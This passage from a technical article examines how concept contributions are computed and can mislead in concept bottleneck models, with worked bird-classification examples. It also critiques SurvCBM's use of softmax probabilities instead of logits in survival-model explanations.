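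That label is slightly imprecise, because a negative score only means "below average". How far below average an absent concept scores depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the raw score is 1 if a bird has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. If one bird in ten has the concept, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a bird without it gets a normalized score of −0.33 and a bird with it gets 3. If nine birds in ten have it, a bird without it gets −3. An absent concept can therefore change a logit a lot if the concept is common, but usually changes it very little if the concept is rare.

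Srivastava and colleagues found that, on the CUB bird photographs, "NOT" reasons made up 23.10% of the top five contributions for Label-free CBM and 0.56% for VLG-CBM, the model trained on an object detector's labels. They consider negative reasons less informative, and a reader who wants to know what a bird looks like would probably agree. But if the model used the absence of a rosy breast, leaving it off the list would misdescribe the calculation.

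### Contributions depend on which classes we compare

Suppose we subtract 1 from every species' weight on "red head" and 2 from every species' weight on "rosy breast". For this bird, the three logits are still 3.9, 0.65 and −0.3, so the prediction stays the same. But the red head now contributes only 1.0 to species A, while the missing rosy breast contributes 2.8 and is now the main reason for the prediction.

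The two models also agree on every other bird. Adding the same list of numbers $v$ to every class's weights changes each logit to

$$\ell_k'=\ell_k+\sum_j v_j s_j$$

The added sum is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it, as the first section showed. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give identical probabilities but different contributions.

What stays fixed is the difference between two classes. For classes $k$ and $l$, concept $j$ contributes

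$$a_{kj}-a_{lj}=(w_{kj}-w_{lj})\,s_j$$

to the gap between their logits, and $v_j$ drops out of the subtraction.

| | Red head | White belly | Rosy breast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, original weights | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Species A, changed weights | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| A minus B, either weights | 2.8 | −0.35 | 0.8 | 3.25 |
| A minus C, either weights | 2.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

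The white belly contributes more to species B than to species A, and setting it to its average raises the probability of A from 0.949 to 0.959. An ordinary bar chart would still show it as a reason for A, because it contributes 0.1 to A. The rosy breast hardly matters for telling A from B, but it matters almost as much as the red head for telling A from C.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model, the concept "citrus fruit" similarly has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", so it would appear high on either class's list of contributions. Orange and yellow colours do more to separate the two classes.

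In practice, training settles on one set of weights because most of these models are trained with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, it is smallest when each concept's median weight across the classes is zero. In our example, this means subtracting 0.4 from the red-head weights and 0.2 from the white-belly weights, which changes the contributions to A to 2.2, 0 and 0.8. With hundreds of classes, most weights on a given concept are usually zero, so a contribution roughly compares the predicted class with a typical class. This convention is sensible, but it comes from the penalty, not the predictions. The difference between each concept's contributions to A and B shows why the model chose A over B.

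### The baseline can change the ranking

Every contribution also compares the image with some reference input, called the baseline. Standardising makes the average training image the baseline, since that image has a score of 0 on every concept. We can pick any other baseline $\beta$ and still get the same logit:

$$\ell_k=\Big(b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\beta_j\Big)+\sum_j w_{kj}(s_j-\beta_j)$$

The part in the large brackets is the logit of the baseline itself. Whatever we add to the baseline leaves the list of contributions and goes into that constant. For species A, three baselines give three different lists:

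| Baseline | Constant | Red head | White belly | Rosy breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bird: 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Typical red-headed bird: 1.8, 0, 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lowest training scores: −0.5, −1.5, −1.0 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 3.9, and each is correct for its own comparison. The red head is the main reason for the prediction when the bird is compared with an average bird, and the missing rosy breast is the main reason when it is compared with other red-headed birds.

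The last row resembles the choice Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) make in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. They score concepts by CLIP similarity, which might range only from 0.1 to 0.3 for a given concept, so a reader can't easily tell a high score from a low one. They rescale each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1, then define the contribution as zero when the rescaled score is 0. A concept that favours a class can then only add to its logit, and a concept that counts against the class can only subtract from it. This makes the charts easier to read, but "NOT rosy breast" disappears from them because the constant now includes the benefit of lacking a rosy breast.

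The choice of baseline still matters when comparing two classes. The rosy breast contributes 2.0 to the gap between classes A and C when the baseline is the average bird, but nothing when the baseline is the lowest score.

### Correlated concepts can trade weight

Suppose we add a fourth concept, "red crown", whose score equals the red-head score on every training image. For species A, the model could keep its weight of 1.5 on "red head" and give "red crown" a weight of 0, use 0.75 for both, or use 3.0 and −1.5. All three versions add 3.0 to this bird's logit, but the two concepts contribute 3.0 and 0 in the first, 1.5 each in the second, and 6.0 and −3.0 in the third, where a red crown looks like evidence against species A.

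These versions give the same predictions on every training image and differ only for birds on which the two scores differ, such as one whose crown is hidden behind a leaf. A penalty on the absolute weights rules out the last version, because its absolute weights total 4.5 instead of 1.5, but the penalty is the same for the first two. A penalty on the squared weights is lowest for the even split. Label-free CBM uses a mixture of the two penalties that is 99% the absolute-weight penalty, so which of two near-duplicates gets the weight may depend on small differences in the data.

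In practice, concept scores are often strongly correlated. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rose and fell together across pictures of cats, dogs and cars. "Tail" was active even for pictures that showed only a cat's face. When scores are this correlated, a large contribution from "tail" may indicate little more than that the picture shows an animal.

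Bénard and colleagues describe another way that irrelevant concepts enter an explanation. If a class's logit depends on a concept along a curve, a linear layer can't fit the curve with that concept alone. It can fit it more closely by adding correlated concepts that make up for one another's errors, so it selects concepts that have no real bearing on the class.

### The link to Shapley values

Many explanation tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the concept scores are revealed one at a time, the expected logit for a class can change after each. A concept's Shapley value is the change when its score is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

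For a linear model with independent concepts, this is easy to work out. Before we reveal concept $j$, our best guess of its score is its mean. Revealing it replaces the mean with the actual score and tells us nothing about the other concepts. The expected logit changes by the same amount in every order, so the average is that amount:

$$\phi_{kj}=w_{kj}\,(s_j-\mathbb{E}[s_j])$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the full proof. Standardised scores have a mean of 0, so the formula reduces to weight times score. The contributions in our first table are therefore also Shapley values if the concept scores are independent.

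If the concepts are correlated, revealing one concept's score changes the expected scores of the others. For example, species B has a weight of 0.9 on white belly and 0 on rosy breast. Suppose these two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, and the red head score is unrelated to both.

1. If we reveal the white belly first, the expected logit rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Revealing the rosy breast then adds nothing, because its weight is 0.
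2. If we reveal the rosy breast first, its score of −1.0 leads us to expect a white-belly score of 0.5. The expected logit rises by 0.45 straight away. The actual white-belly score is also 0.5, so revealing it adds nothing.

The average over the two orders is 0.225 for each concept. The rosy breast gets half the credit even though B's logit doesn't depend on it.

In general, a concept's Shapley value can then depend on all the weights and all the scores. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) derives the formula for normally distributed features:

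$$\phi_j=\beta^{\top}D_j\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\beta$ denotes the model's weights, $x$ the inputs, $\mu$ their means, and $D_j$ a matrix that depends on the correlations. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the same distinction for models with several outputs, where each value depends only on its own feature if the features are independent, but not if they are correlated.

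Another version of the Shapley value is designed to ignore correlations between concepts. It fills in the unrevealed concepts with values drawn independently of the revealed ones. For a linear model, this gives each concept's weight times its distance from the mean, even when concepts are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two versions on a simulated model with weights of 1, 2 and 3. They agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, the version that accounts for correlations splits credit between them.

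The plain formula better describes what a linear label predictor computed, because it gives zero credit to a concept with zero weight. The other version also reflects which concepts tend to occur together. That can be useful for studying the data, but this version shouldn't be used in a chart meant to explain why the model predicted B.

### Problems with percentages

Contributions may be easier to understand as percentages, such as "red head: 77%" instead of "red head: 3.0". The simplest way to calculate the percentages is to divide each contribution by the total. *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) instead applies a softmax to the contributions. In one of its examples, the model identifies a primula, and the contributions are 98% for "heart-shaped petals" and 1% for "white petals".

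For our bird, the two methods give different pictures, and the softmax figures also depend on the size of the weights:

| Contribution to A | Plain share | Softmax | Softmax after doubling all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red head, 3.0 | 76.9% | 85.8% | 98.5% |
| White belly, 0.1 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Rosy breast, 0.8 | 20.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

Doubling all the weights makes the model more confident but leaves each concept's share of the logit unchanged. The softmax percentages do change, because they depend on the differences between contributions, not their ratios. From the primula's 98% and 1%, we can tell only that the two contributions differ by about 4.6. They could be 4.7 and 0.1, or 10.0 and 5.4. In the second case, the white petals contributed more than half as much as the heart-shaped ones.

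The softmax also gives a positive share to every concept, including those that contributed nothing or counted against the class. Wickramanayake and colleagues' bird model has 398 concepts. If we expanded our example from three concepts to 398 by adding 395 with zero contribution, the red head's softmax share would drop from 86% to about 5%, although the logit would stay the same.

Plain shares are also hard to interpret when contributions have different signs. Species C gets 0.8, 0.1 and −1.2, which add up to −0.3. Dividing each by this total gives −267%, −33% and 400%, so the positive contributions get negative shares. A bar chart of the signed contributions, with the bias and the remaining concepts as separate bars, avoids both problems.

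### How many concepts the list leaves out

A chart usually shows the five or ten largest contributions, and the rest may add up to more than the ones shown. Srivastava and colleagues give an example from LaBo, which uses concepts generated by GPT-3. The top five concepts for one bird contributed 0.02 each, and all the others together contributed 41.25. For Label-free CBM on the same bird, the top five added up to 7.10 and the rest to 4.22.

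To measure this, they count how many concepts each class uses. With $C$ classes, the number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\{w_{kj}\neq 0\}$$

Our three species have 3, 2 and 3 non-zero weights, so the NEC is 8/3, or about 2.7. Bénard and colleagues cite about 500 non-zero weights for a Post-hoc CBM with ten classes, an NEC of about 50. Srivastava and colleagues recommend an NEC of about 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision.

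One test of what a short list misses kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and set the others to zero. This changed 49.21% of Label-free CBM's predictions, 81.40% of LaBo's, and 98.34% of those from LM4CV, a model that links every class to every concept. For these three models, a top-five list often leaves out concepts that decide the prediction. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it had already been trained to an NEC of 5 (an average of five nonzero weights per class), so there was little left to remove.

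NEC has some limits as a measure of how simple an explanation is:

- It depends on the arbitrary shift in the weights. The version of our bird model with the smallest absolute weights makes the same predictions with an NEC of 1.7.
- It counts concepts per class, but a prediction is a choice between classes. Telling two classes apart can involve the concepts of both.
- It doesn't test whether the concepts mean what their names say. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues' model with 512 *random* concepts reached 68.91% accuracy at an NEC of 5, while Label-free CBM reached 53.51%.

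Newer measures address some of this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extends NEC to a "number of contributing concepts", measured for individual decisions instead of classes. *Clarity* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of sparsity (the share of concepts that are inactive for an image), the precision of the active concepts and the accuracy of the final answer. The harmonic mean stays low if any of the three is low. A model with 0.95 for sparsity, 0.3 for precision and 0.9 for accuracy gets 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.72.

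Bénard and colleagues offer a more principled way to decide how long the list should be. They look for a *prime implicant*, a set of concepts that guarantees the prediction whatever the other scores are, and from which no concept can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

Suppose every score in our bird model can range from −1 to 2. If we fix only the red head at 2.0, it contributes 2.8 to A's lead over B. In the worst case, the white belly takes away 1.4 and the rosy breast takes away 1.6, so B wins by 0.2. If we also fix the rosy breast at −1.0, A leads B by at least 2.2 and leads C by 4.2. "Red head" and "NOT rosy breast" are therefore enough to guarantee A, and we can leave out the white belly. This calculation uses only differences between classes, so shifting the weights doesn't affect it. It is rather cautious, though, because it includes combinations of scores that may never occur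 in a real bird.

### When the label predictor isn't linear

Some label predictors have no single weight for each concept and class, so their designers have to define contributions in another way.

**A curve for each concept.** Bénard and colleagues' model stays closest to the linear one. They train boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, to predict each class from the concept scores. They then break the result into a sum of separate functions:

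$$\ell_k=b_k+\sum_j f_{kj}(s_j)+\text{terms for combinations of concepts}$$

The contribution of concept $j$ is now $f_{kj}(s_j)$, which a reader can look up on a graph. For example, the contribution of a beak score might reach 2.0 when the score is 0.5 and grow by only 0.1 above that. Bénard and colleagues often drop the terms for combinations, discard any function that accounts for too little of the variation in the logit, and force most curves to go only up or only down. The contributions still add up to the logit, and comparisons between classes work as before.

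**Choquet integrals.** Kazmierczak and colleagues use a formula from decision theory that lets concepts interact in pairs. For scores $u_j$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$C(u)=\sum_j a_j u_j+\sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big)$$

No weight is negative, and all of them add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, while the maximum is high if either is. The Shapley value of a concept is its own weight plus half of each pair weight that involves it:

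$$\text{Shap}(j)=a_j+\tfrac12\sum_{l\neq j}(b_{jl}+c_{jl})$$

Suppose "muzzle" scores 0.9 and "tail" scores 0.2. Their individual weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the minimum of the two scores has a weight of 0.4, and the maximum has a weight of 0.2. The output is 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.55, and the Shapley values are 0.6 for the muzzle and 0.4 for the tail. The Shapley values don't depend on the scores, so they are the same for every picture and describe how important each concept is to the formula in general. Multiplying them by the scores and adding the results gives 0.62 instead of 0.55, so they can't serve as contributions to this prediction.

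CHOQOLATE uses two layers of these formulas. The first combines the concepts into a few groups, eight in the main experiments, and the second turns the groups into class scores. Eight groups are very few for the 200 bird species in CUB, and accuracy there was only 34.20%, close to the 35.84% of the best competing method with the same limit. Since no weight can be negative, the explanations can't give a concept's absence as a reason for a prediction. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the example of a model that predicts "car" because it detects no ears.

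**A series of decisions.** *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) replaces the single layer with a tree. At each branching point, a small linear layer and a softmax use a few concepts to divide the probability among the branches. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction for that class. For example, if a picture has a 0.99 chance of being an animal, a 0.95 chance of being domestic if it is an animal, and a 0.80 chance of being a cat if it is a domestic animal, the product for "cat" is 0.75 before the correction.

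The explanation is the path through the tree, with the main concepts at each step. For one cat, "facial markings" and "fur texture" led to the animal branch. "Whisker pads" and "pointed ears" then ruled out frogs, birds and deer, and "sensory whiskers" helped separate the cat from dogs and horses. An ordinary CBM's list of concepts for the same picture included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the tree had an NEC of 6.9 and an accuracy of 91.59%, compared with 56.8 and 91.15% for a Post-hoc CBM.

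Each step shows which alternatives are being compared, which an ordinary list of contributions doesn't do. But a concept no longer has one total contribution, because similar concepts can appear at several steps. A mistake near the top also limits the final probability. If the first step gives "animal" a probability of 0.1, even perfect evidence for a cat further down can't raise the product above 0.1. The concept scores can still be wrong. For a picture of a belted kingfisher, one of the active concepts was "orange streaks", which the bird didn't have.

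**Conditional probabilities.** Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train three networks to measure how well an image fits a class, how well the image fits a set of concepts, and how well the concepts fit the class. Each network outputs a number called an energy, which is lower when the fit is better. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy.

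This leaves no weights to multiply by scores, so Xu and colleagues calculate probabilities such as $p(c_k\mid y)$, the chance that a bird of species $y$ has concept $c_k$, and $p(c_k\mid c_{k'},y)$, the chance that it has $c_k$ given that it also has $c_{k'}$. The top concepts were black eyes and a black bill for the black-and-white warbler, and a yellow breast and a yellow belly for the Kentucky warbler. The estimates were close to the real frequencies in the data, with average errors below 0.01 for the relations between pairs of concepts.

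These probabilities, $p(c_k\mid y)$, measure how typical each concept is of the species, not how much it helps to identify the species. Suppose 95% of black-and-white warblers have black eyes, and so do 90% of other birds. Black eyes would rank high on the warbler's list, but seeing them would multiply the odds of a warbler by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Also, the network that compares the image directly with the class bypasses the concepts, so no list of concepts can fully account for the prediction.

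**Masking.** *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) measures a concept's contribution in ordinary image classifiers by masking the internal channels that matter most for that concept. It replaces up to about 20 of these channels, one by one, with the average value of the layer's channels and records how far the class probability falls as each is replaced. The contribution is the area under the resulting curve, and it can be negative if the probability rises instead.

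This method works without a linear layer, but its results need not add up to any particular total. A channel may also represent several concepts, so masking the channels for "red head" may remove part of "red crown" as well. Because the method measures probabilities, a concept can seem unimportant when the other concepts are enough to keep the predicted probability high.

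## Contributions of concepts with several values: softmax probabilities times coefficients

The contribution of a concept such as "red head" is one logit multiplied by one weight. The contribution of a concept with three possible values, such as three types of tumour, has to combine three logits with three weights, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds.

SurvCBM, the bottleneck version of the survival models by Kirpichenko and colleagues, is a good case because all of its concepts have at least two values. Its weighted-sum version computes predictions from logits, but their February 2025 preprint explains them with softmax probabilities. The preprint's equations are enough to show what goes wrong.

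### Event times, censoring and the Cox model

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, but researchers often don't get to see the event. They know only that a patient survived more than five years if she is still alive when a five-year study ends, or more than two years if she drops out after two. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* calls both observations censored. Leaving such patients out would make survival look shorter than it is, because the people who live longest are the most likely to still be alive when a study ends.

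The prediction is usually a survival function $S(t)$, the probability that the event happens later than time $t$. The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, starts from the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among people who haven't had it yet. Everyone shares a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$, and each person's inputs $x_j$ multiply it by a factor that stays constant over time:

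$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{\theta(x)}\qquad \theta(x)=\sum_j b_j x_j\qquad S(t\mid x)=S_0(t)^{e^{\theta(x)}}$$

The $b_j$ are the model's coefficients, $\theta$ is the risk score, and $S_0(t)$ is the survival function for a risk score of zero. Suppose $S_0$ is 0.80 after five years. A risk score of 0.69 doubles the hazard, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, so a patient with that score has a five-year survival probability of $0.80^2=0.64$.

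To fit the coefficients, statisticians usually take each death in turn and work out how likely it was that this patient died, and not one of the others still in the study. *CoxKAN*, a paper on interpretable survival models, gives the standard formula, in which each death contributes the fraction

$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{at risk}}e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is a softmax over patients. If three patients remain, with risk scores of 1, 0 and 0, the first has a 0.58 probability of being the next to die. If we add 2 to all three scores, the probability is still 0.58. The data therefore can't determine a constant in the risk score, so the Cox model leaves it out, and the baseline hazard sets the overall level of risk.

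### How SurvCBM works

SurvCBM has one convolutional network per concept. Each network receives the whole image and outputs one logit for each value its concept can take. A single network could produce all the logits, but Kirpichenko and colleagues got more robust results with separate ones. The logits then go into a survival model, either the Cox model or the Beran estimator, a method that weights training cases by their closeness to the new case.

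All the parts train together. Let $s_{ij}$ be the logit for value $j$ of concept $i$, $\pi_{ij}$ its softmax probability among that concept's values, $y_i$ the concept's true value and $m$ the number of concepts. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\alpha\,C_{\text{smooth}}+(1-\alpha)\Big(-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\pi_{i,y_i}\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the concept loss, which is small when the true value of each concept gets a high probability. $C_{\text{smooth}}$ is a smoothed version of the C-index, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between it and the concept loss.

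The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Suppose one patient dies in year 2, a second drops out in year 3, and a third dies in year 5. We can compare the first with each of the others, since both outlived her, but we don't know whether the second outlived the third. If the model predicts 3, 2.5 and 6 years, it orders one of the two comparable pairs correctly, for a C-index of 0.5, about the same as random guessing. The smoothed version scores each pair with a sigmoid of the difference between the predicted times, instead of as right or wrong, so training can improve it in small steps.

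Kirpichenko and colleagues test the model on pictures they put together themselves, with made-up event times. In the first dataset, each picture combines four handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The digit in each position is a concept with ten values, so the survival model receives 40 logits. The event time is

$$T=\left(\frac{-\ln u}{\lambda\,e^{b\cdot c}}\right)^{1/\nu}$$

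where $c$ lists the four digits, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, $\nu$ is 2 and $b$ is (0.5, 1.5, −1, 0.001). For the digits 2, 1, 3 and 5, $b\cdot c$ is −0.495 and the median event time is about 107. Changing the second digit from 1 to 2 multiplies the hazard by 4.5 and cuts the median to about 50. Changing the fourth digit makes almost no difference. The researchers also censor cases at random, and in their tests of different sample sizes they left only 33% uncensored.

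Each image in the second dataset combines four CIFAR-10 photographs. The concepts are the number of animals, the number of vehicles, the number of flying objects and whether there is a cat. The three counts run from 0 to 4 and the cat concept has two values, so there are 17 logits.

SurvCBM ordered event times better than a network without concepts or one that learned the concepts only as a side task. On the digits, its advantage was largest with the Cox model, which isn't surprising, since a Cox model generated the event times. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the Cox version didn't give satisfactory results, even though a Cox model generated those times too.

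In a variant of the digit data, $\sin(b\cdot c)+1.001$ replaces $e^{b\cdot c}$. With the Cox model, all three networks had similar C-indices on this variant, and more training data hardly helped. Kirpichenko and colleagues attribute this to hazards that are no longer proportional, but the hazards are still proportional because the new formula multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor that stays constant over time. The Cox model has difficulty because the logarithm of this factor is no longer a weighted sum of the digits.

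### The explanation rule and the evidence for it

To explain a prediction from the Cox version, Kirpichenko and colleagues turn each concept's logits into probabilities and multiply them by the trained coefficients:

$$r_i=b_i\cdot\pi_i=\sum_j b_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}$$

The reported contribution $r_i$ is an average of the concept's coefficients, weighted by the probability of each value. If tumour types A, B and C have coefficients of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the contribution is close to 0.5 for a patient who almost certainly has type A.

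The evidence for this rule is four example pictures, two from each dataset, shown with the importance of each concept. The paper lists these importances next to the coefficients that generated the event times, which were (0, 7, 10, 14) for the digits and (−0.7, 1.5, −2.0, 5.0) for the photographs. It doesn't measure how well the two agree, either for these pictures or across a test set. The researchers measured the C-index and the concept accuracy over 100 repetitions, but these metrics evaluate the predictions, not the explanations. Two of the four examples also come from the dataset on which the Cox version predicted poorly.

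Made-up data would allow a much better test, because the true terms are known. With the coefficients (0, 7, 10, 14) and the digits 3, 7, 0 and 1, the terms are 0, 49, 0 and 14. The third digit adds nothing because it is zero, even though its coefficient is larger than the second digit's. The contributions for a single picture therefore can't be checked against the coefficients alone. A researcher could instead check, over thousands of pictures, whether the second digit's reported contribution rises by 7 with each step from 0 to 9, and whether the contributions of the other digits rise by their own coefficients.

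That test would have a problem on the CIFAR-10 pictures because all ten categories are either animals or vehicles, so the two counts always add up to four. The coefficients −0.7 for animals and 1.5 for vehicles therefore give the same event times as −2.2 and 0, with a constant of 6 moved into the baseline, and even a perfect model couldn't recover which pair generated the data. For three animals and one vehicle, the terms are −2.1 and 1.5 with the first pair, and −6.6 and 0 with the second.

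### Trained on logits, explained with probabilities

The Cox model in SurvCBM never receives the probabilities. The term it adds to the risk score for concept $i$ is

$$a_i=b_i\cdot s_i=\sum_j b_{ij}\,s_{ij}$$

The paper's introduction describes the explanation as coefficients combined with logits. The later section on explanations uses probabilities instead, perhaps because they are easier to read, but gives no reason for the change.

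Suppose a patient's logits for tumour types A, B and C are 4, 1 and −2, and the coefficients are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. The model multiplies the logits by the coefficients, so tumour type adds 2.0 − 0.2 − 2.0 = −0.2 to the risk score. The explanation uses the softmax probabilities instead, which are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and reports a contribution of about +0.47. The explanation therefore shows tumour type raising the risk, although tumour type lowers the risk in the model. If the other concepts add nothing and the baseline five-year survival is 0.80, the model predicts a survival of 0.83, whereas a risk score of 0.47 would give 0.70.

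The reported contribution has the wrong sign mainly because of type C. Type C's probability is nearly zero, so it adds almost nothing to the reported contribution. But its logit of −2 times its coefficient of 1.0 lowers the risk score by two points, as much as type A raises it.

One could object that a sign depends on the baseline, as the previous section showed. If this term is below −0.2 for most patients, then this patient's tumour type does raise her risk compared with theirs. We can avoid that question by comparing patients directly:

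| | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities | Model's term | Reported contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 4, 1, −2 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | −0.2 | 0.47 |
| Patient 2 | 4, −2, 1 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 | 3.4 | 0.52 |
| Patient 3 | 8, 2, −4 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | −0.4 | 0.50 |

Patients 1 and 2 both have type A with a probability of 95%, and they differ only in that the logits of the two unlikely types are swapped. Going by the reported contributions, patient 2's hazard should be about 6% higher than patient 1's, but in the model it is about 37 times as high. Patient 3's logits are twice those of patient 1, which raises the reported contribution but lowers the model's term.

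These logits and coefficients are invented. The algebra shows that the explanation can fail this badly, but we can't tell how often it did because the paper doesn't report the trained values.

The choice of numbers to multiply by the coefficients also matters for other survival models. *Evaluating Foundation Models with Pathological Concept Learning for Kidney Cancer* (2025) also feeds a CBM's logits into a Cox model, which ranks patients by survival more accurately than Cox models that use a network's unnamed features. A contribution chart for that model would have to use the logits. In *Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?*, Borole, Wang and colleagues (2025) present another survival CBM, which predicts risk for breast cancer patients from gene expression and clinical data. They want its explanations to build trust among clinicians, so it is especially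 important that the explanations use the same numbers as the model's prediction.

### A change in risk that the explanation can't show

If all three of patient 1's logits rise by 1, to 5, 2 and −1, the probabilities stay the same, because a softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The reported contribution is therefore still 0.47. But the model's term becomes 2.5 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.1, so her hazard is 3.7 times as high as before, and her predicted five-year survival falls from 0.83 to 0.51.

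In general, adding a number $d$ to all of a concept's logits gives

$$\sum_j b_{ij}(s_{ij}+d)=\sum_j b_{ij}s_{ij}+d\sum_j b_{ij}$$

The risk score changes unless the concept's coefficients sum to zero. Here they sum to 1.3, and SurvCBM's loss does not require a sum of zero.

The concept loss doesn't limit the shift either, since it depends only on the probabilities. If the patient has type A, this concept's loss is 0.051 both before and after the shift. The survival part of the loss does change, so training can use the shift to rank patients better.

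The baseline hazard could absorb a shift in the logits that was the same for every patient, but the network for tumour type takes the whole image as input and can set a different overall level for each patient. Each concept therefore gives the Cox model one extra number per image that no concept label controls. That number could carry information unrelated to the concept, which is a form of leakage. In the digit pictures, for instance, the overall level of the first digit's logits could depend on the second digit, and neither digit's reported contribution would show it. Kirpichenko and colleagues tuned weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, which may keep the levels from growing very large but doesn't tie them to the concepts.

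### An arbitrary constant for each concept

Suppose we retrain the model so that its Cox layer receives the probabilities. The product $b_i\cdot\pi_i$ is now the model's own term, and shifting a concept's logits no longer affects the prediction. However, the probabilities of a concept's values always sum to one, so adding $d$ to all of its coefficients adds exactly $d$ to every patient's risk score:

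$$\sum_j(b_{ij}+d)\,\pi_{ij}=\sum_j b_{ij}\pi_{ij}+d$$

If we also multiply the baseline hazard by $e^{-d}$, every patient keeps the same survival function. Only the concept's contribution has changed.

This can change the order of the concepts in a chart. For example, patient 1 could have a second concept, "dead tissue", with a coefficient of 0 if absent and 0.6 if present. If the probability that it is present is 90%, it contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

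| Coefficients for types A, B, C | Baseline hazard | Tumour type | Dead tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 | × 1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 1.5, 0.8, 2.0 | × 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| −0.5, −1.2, 0 | × 2.72 | −0.53 | 0.54 |

All three models make the same prediction for every patient, but tumour type is the second most important reason for a higher risk in the first row, the most important reason for a higher risk in the second, and a reason for a lower risk in the third.

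This argument assumes that the baseline hazard adjusts to the coefficients, as it does in standard Cox software, but Kirpichenko and colleagues write that their baseline doesn't depend on the coefficients. If they hold it fixed during fitting, an added constant moves every patient's survival curve in the same direction but doesn't change the patients' order. The C-index depends only on that order, so it would be the same for all three models.

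The paper seems to contain an accidental example of the same problem. For another set of explanations, it lists 40 generating coefficients for the digit pictures, ten for each position. All ten are 0.5 for the first position and 1.5 for the second, and the rest are close to zero. The researchers conclude that the first two digits are important. But if each coefficient belongs to one possible digit, any digit in the first position adds 0.5 and any digit in the second adds 1.5, so every picture has the same risk and none of the digits matters. Presumably the researchers multiplied each position's coefficient by the digit itself, as in their formula with four coefficients.

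### How to repair the contributions

Training on probabilities is the most useful change. The explanation then uses the same inputs as the model, and each concept's term stays between that concept's smallest and largest coefficients. With coefficients of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the term could not reach 3.4, as it did for patient 2.

Utkin, Konstantinov and Verbova, three of SurvCBM's four authors, later used pictures of four digits again in *Concept-Based Learning in Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2025), which estimates how much a treatment would change a person's outcome. Their model feeds concept probabilities into two linear layers, one predicting the outcome with treatment and the other the outcome without it. The paper cites a 2025 journal version of the SurvCBM paper as an earlier use of similar data, but doesn't discuss the mismatch between logits and probabilities. The journal version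 may have changed the rule in the preprint.

Utkin and colleagues measure a concept's importance by its weight in the treatment layer minus its weight in the other layer. For a picture of the digits 4, 6, 2 and 0, the most important concept was "5", which isn't in the picture. They take this as a sign that the absence of a concept can matter, and they say the result holds only for this picture. But a linear layer's weights are the same for every picture, so "5" would come first for all of them. Explaining the prediction for a particular picture also requires the concept probabilities.

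They do if we subtract each concept's average contribution:

$$a_i=\sum_j b_{ij}\,(\pi_{ij}-\bar\pi_{ij})$$

Here $\bar\pi_{ij}$ is the average probability of value $j$ over the training cases. Suppose the averages for the three tumour types are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average contribution is then 0.30, and tumour type's contribution for patient 1 is 0.47 − 0.30 = 0.17. Adding 1 to all three coefficients raises both 0.47 and 0.30 by 1, so the difference remains 0.17. If dead tissue has an average probability of 50%, its contribution is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24, which is larger than tumour type's in all three rows of the table.

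As with single-valued concepts, the contribution depends on the baseline, which here is the group we average over. At a hospital that mostly treats type A, where the average probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, patient 1's tumour type contributes only 0.06. A chart should therefore name the comparison group.

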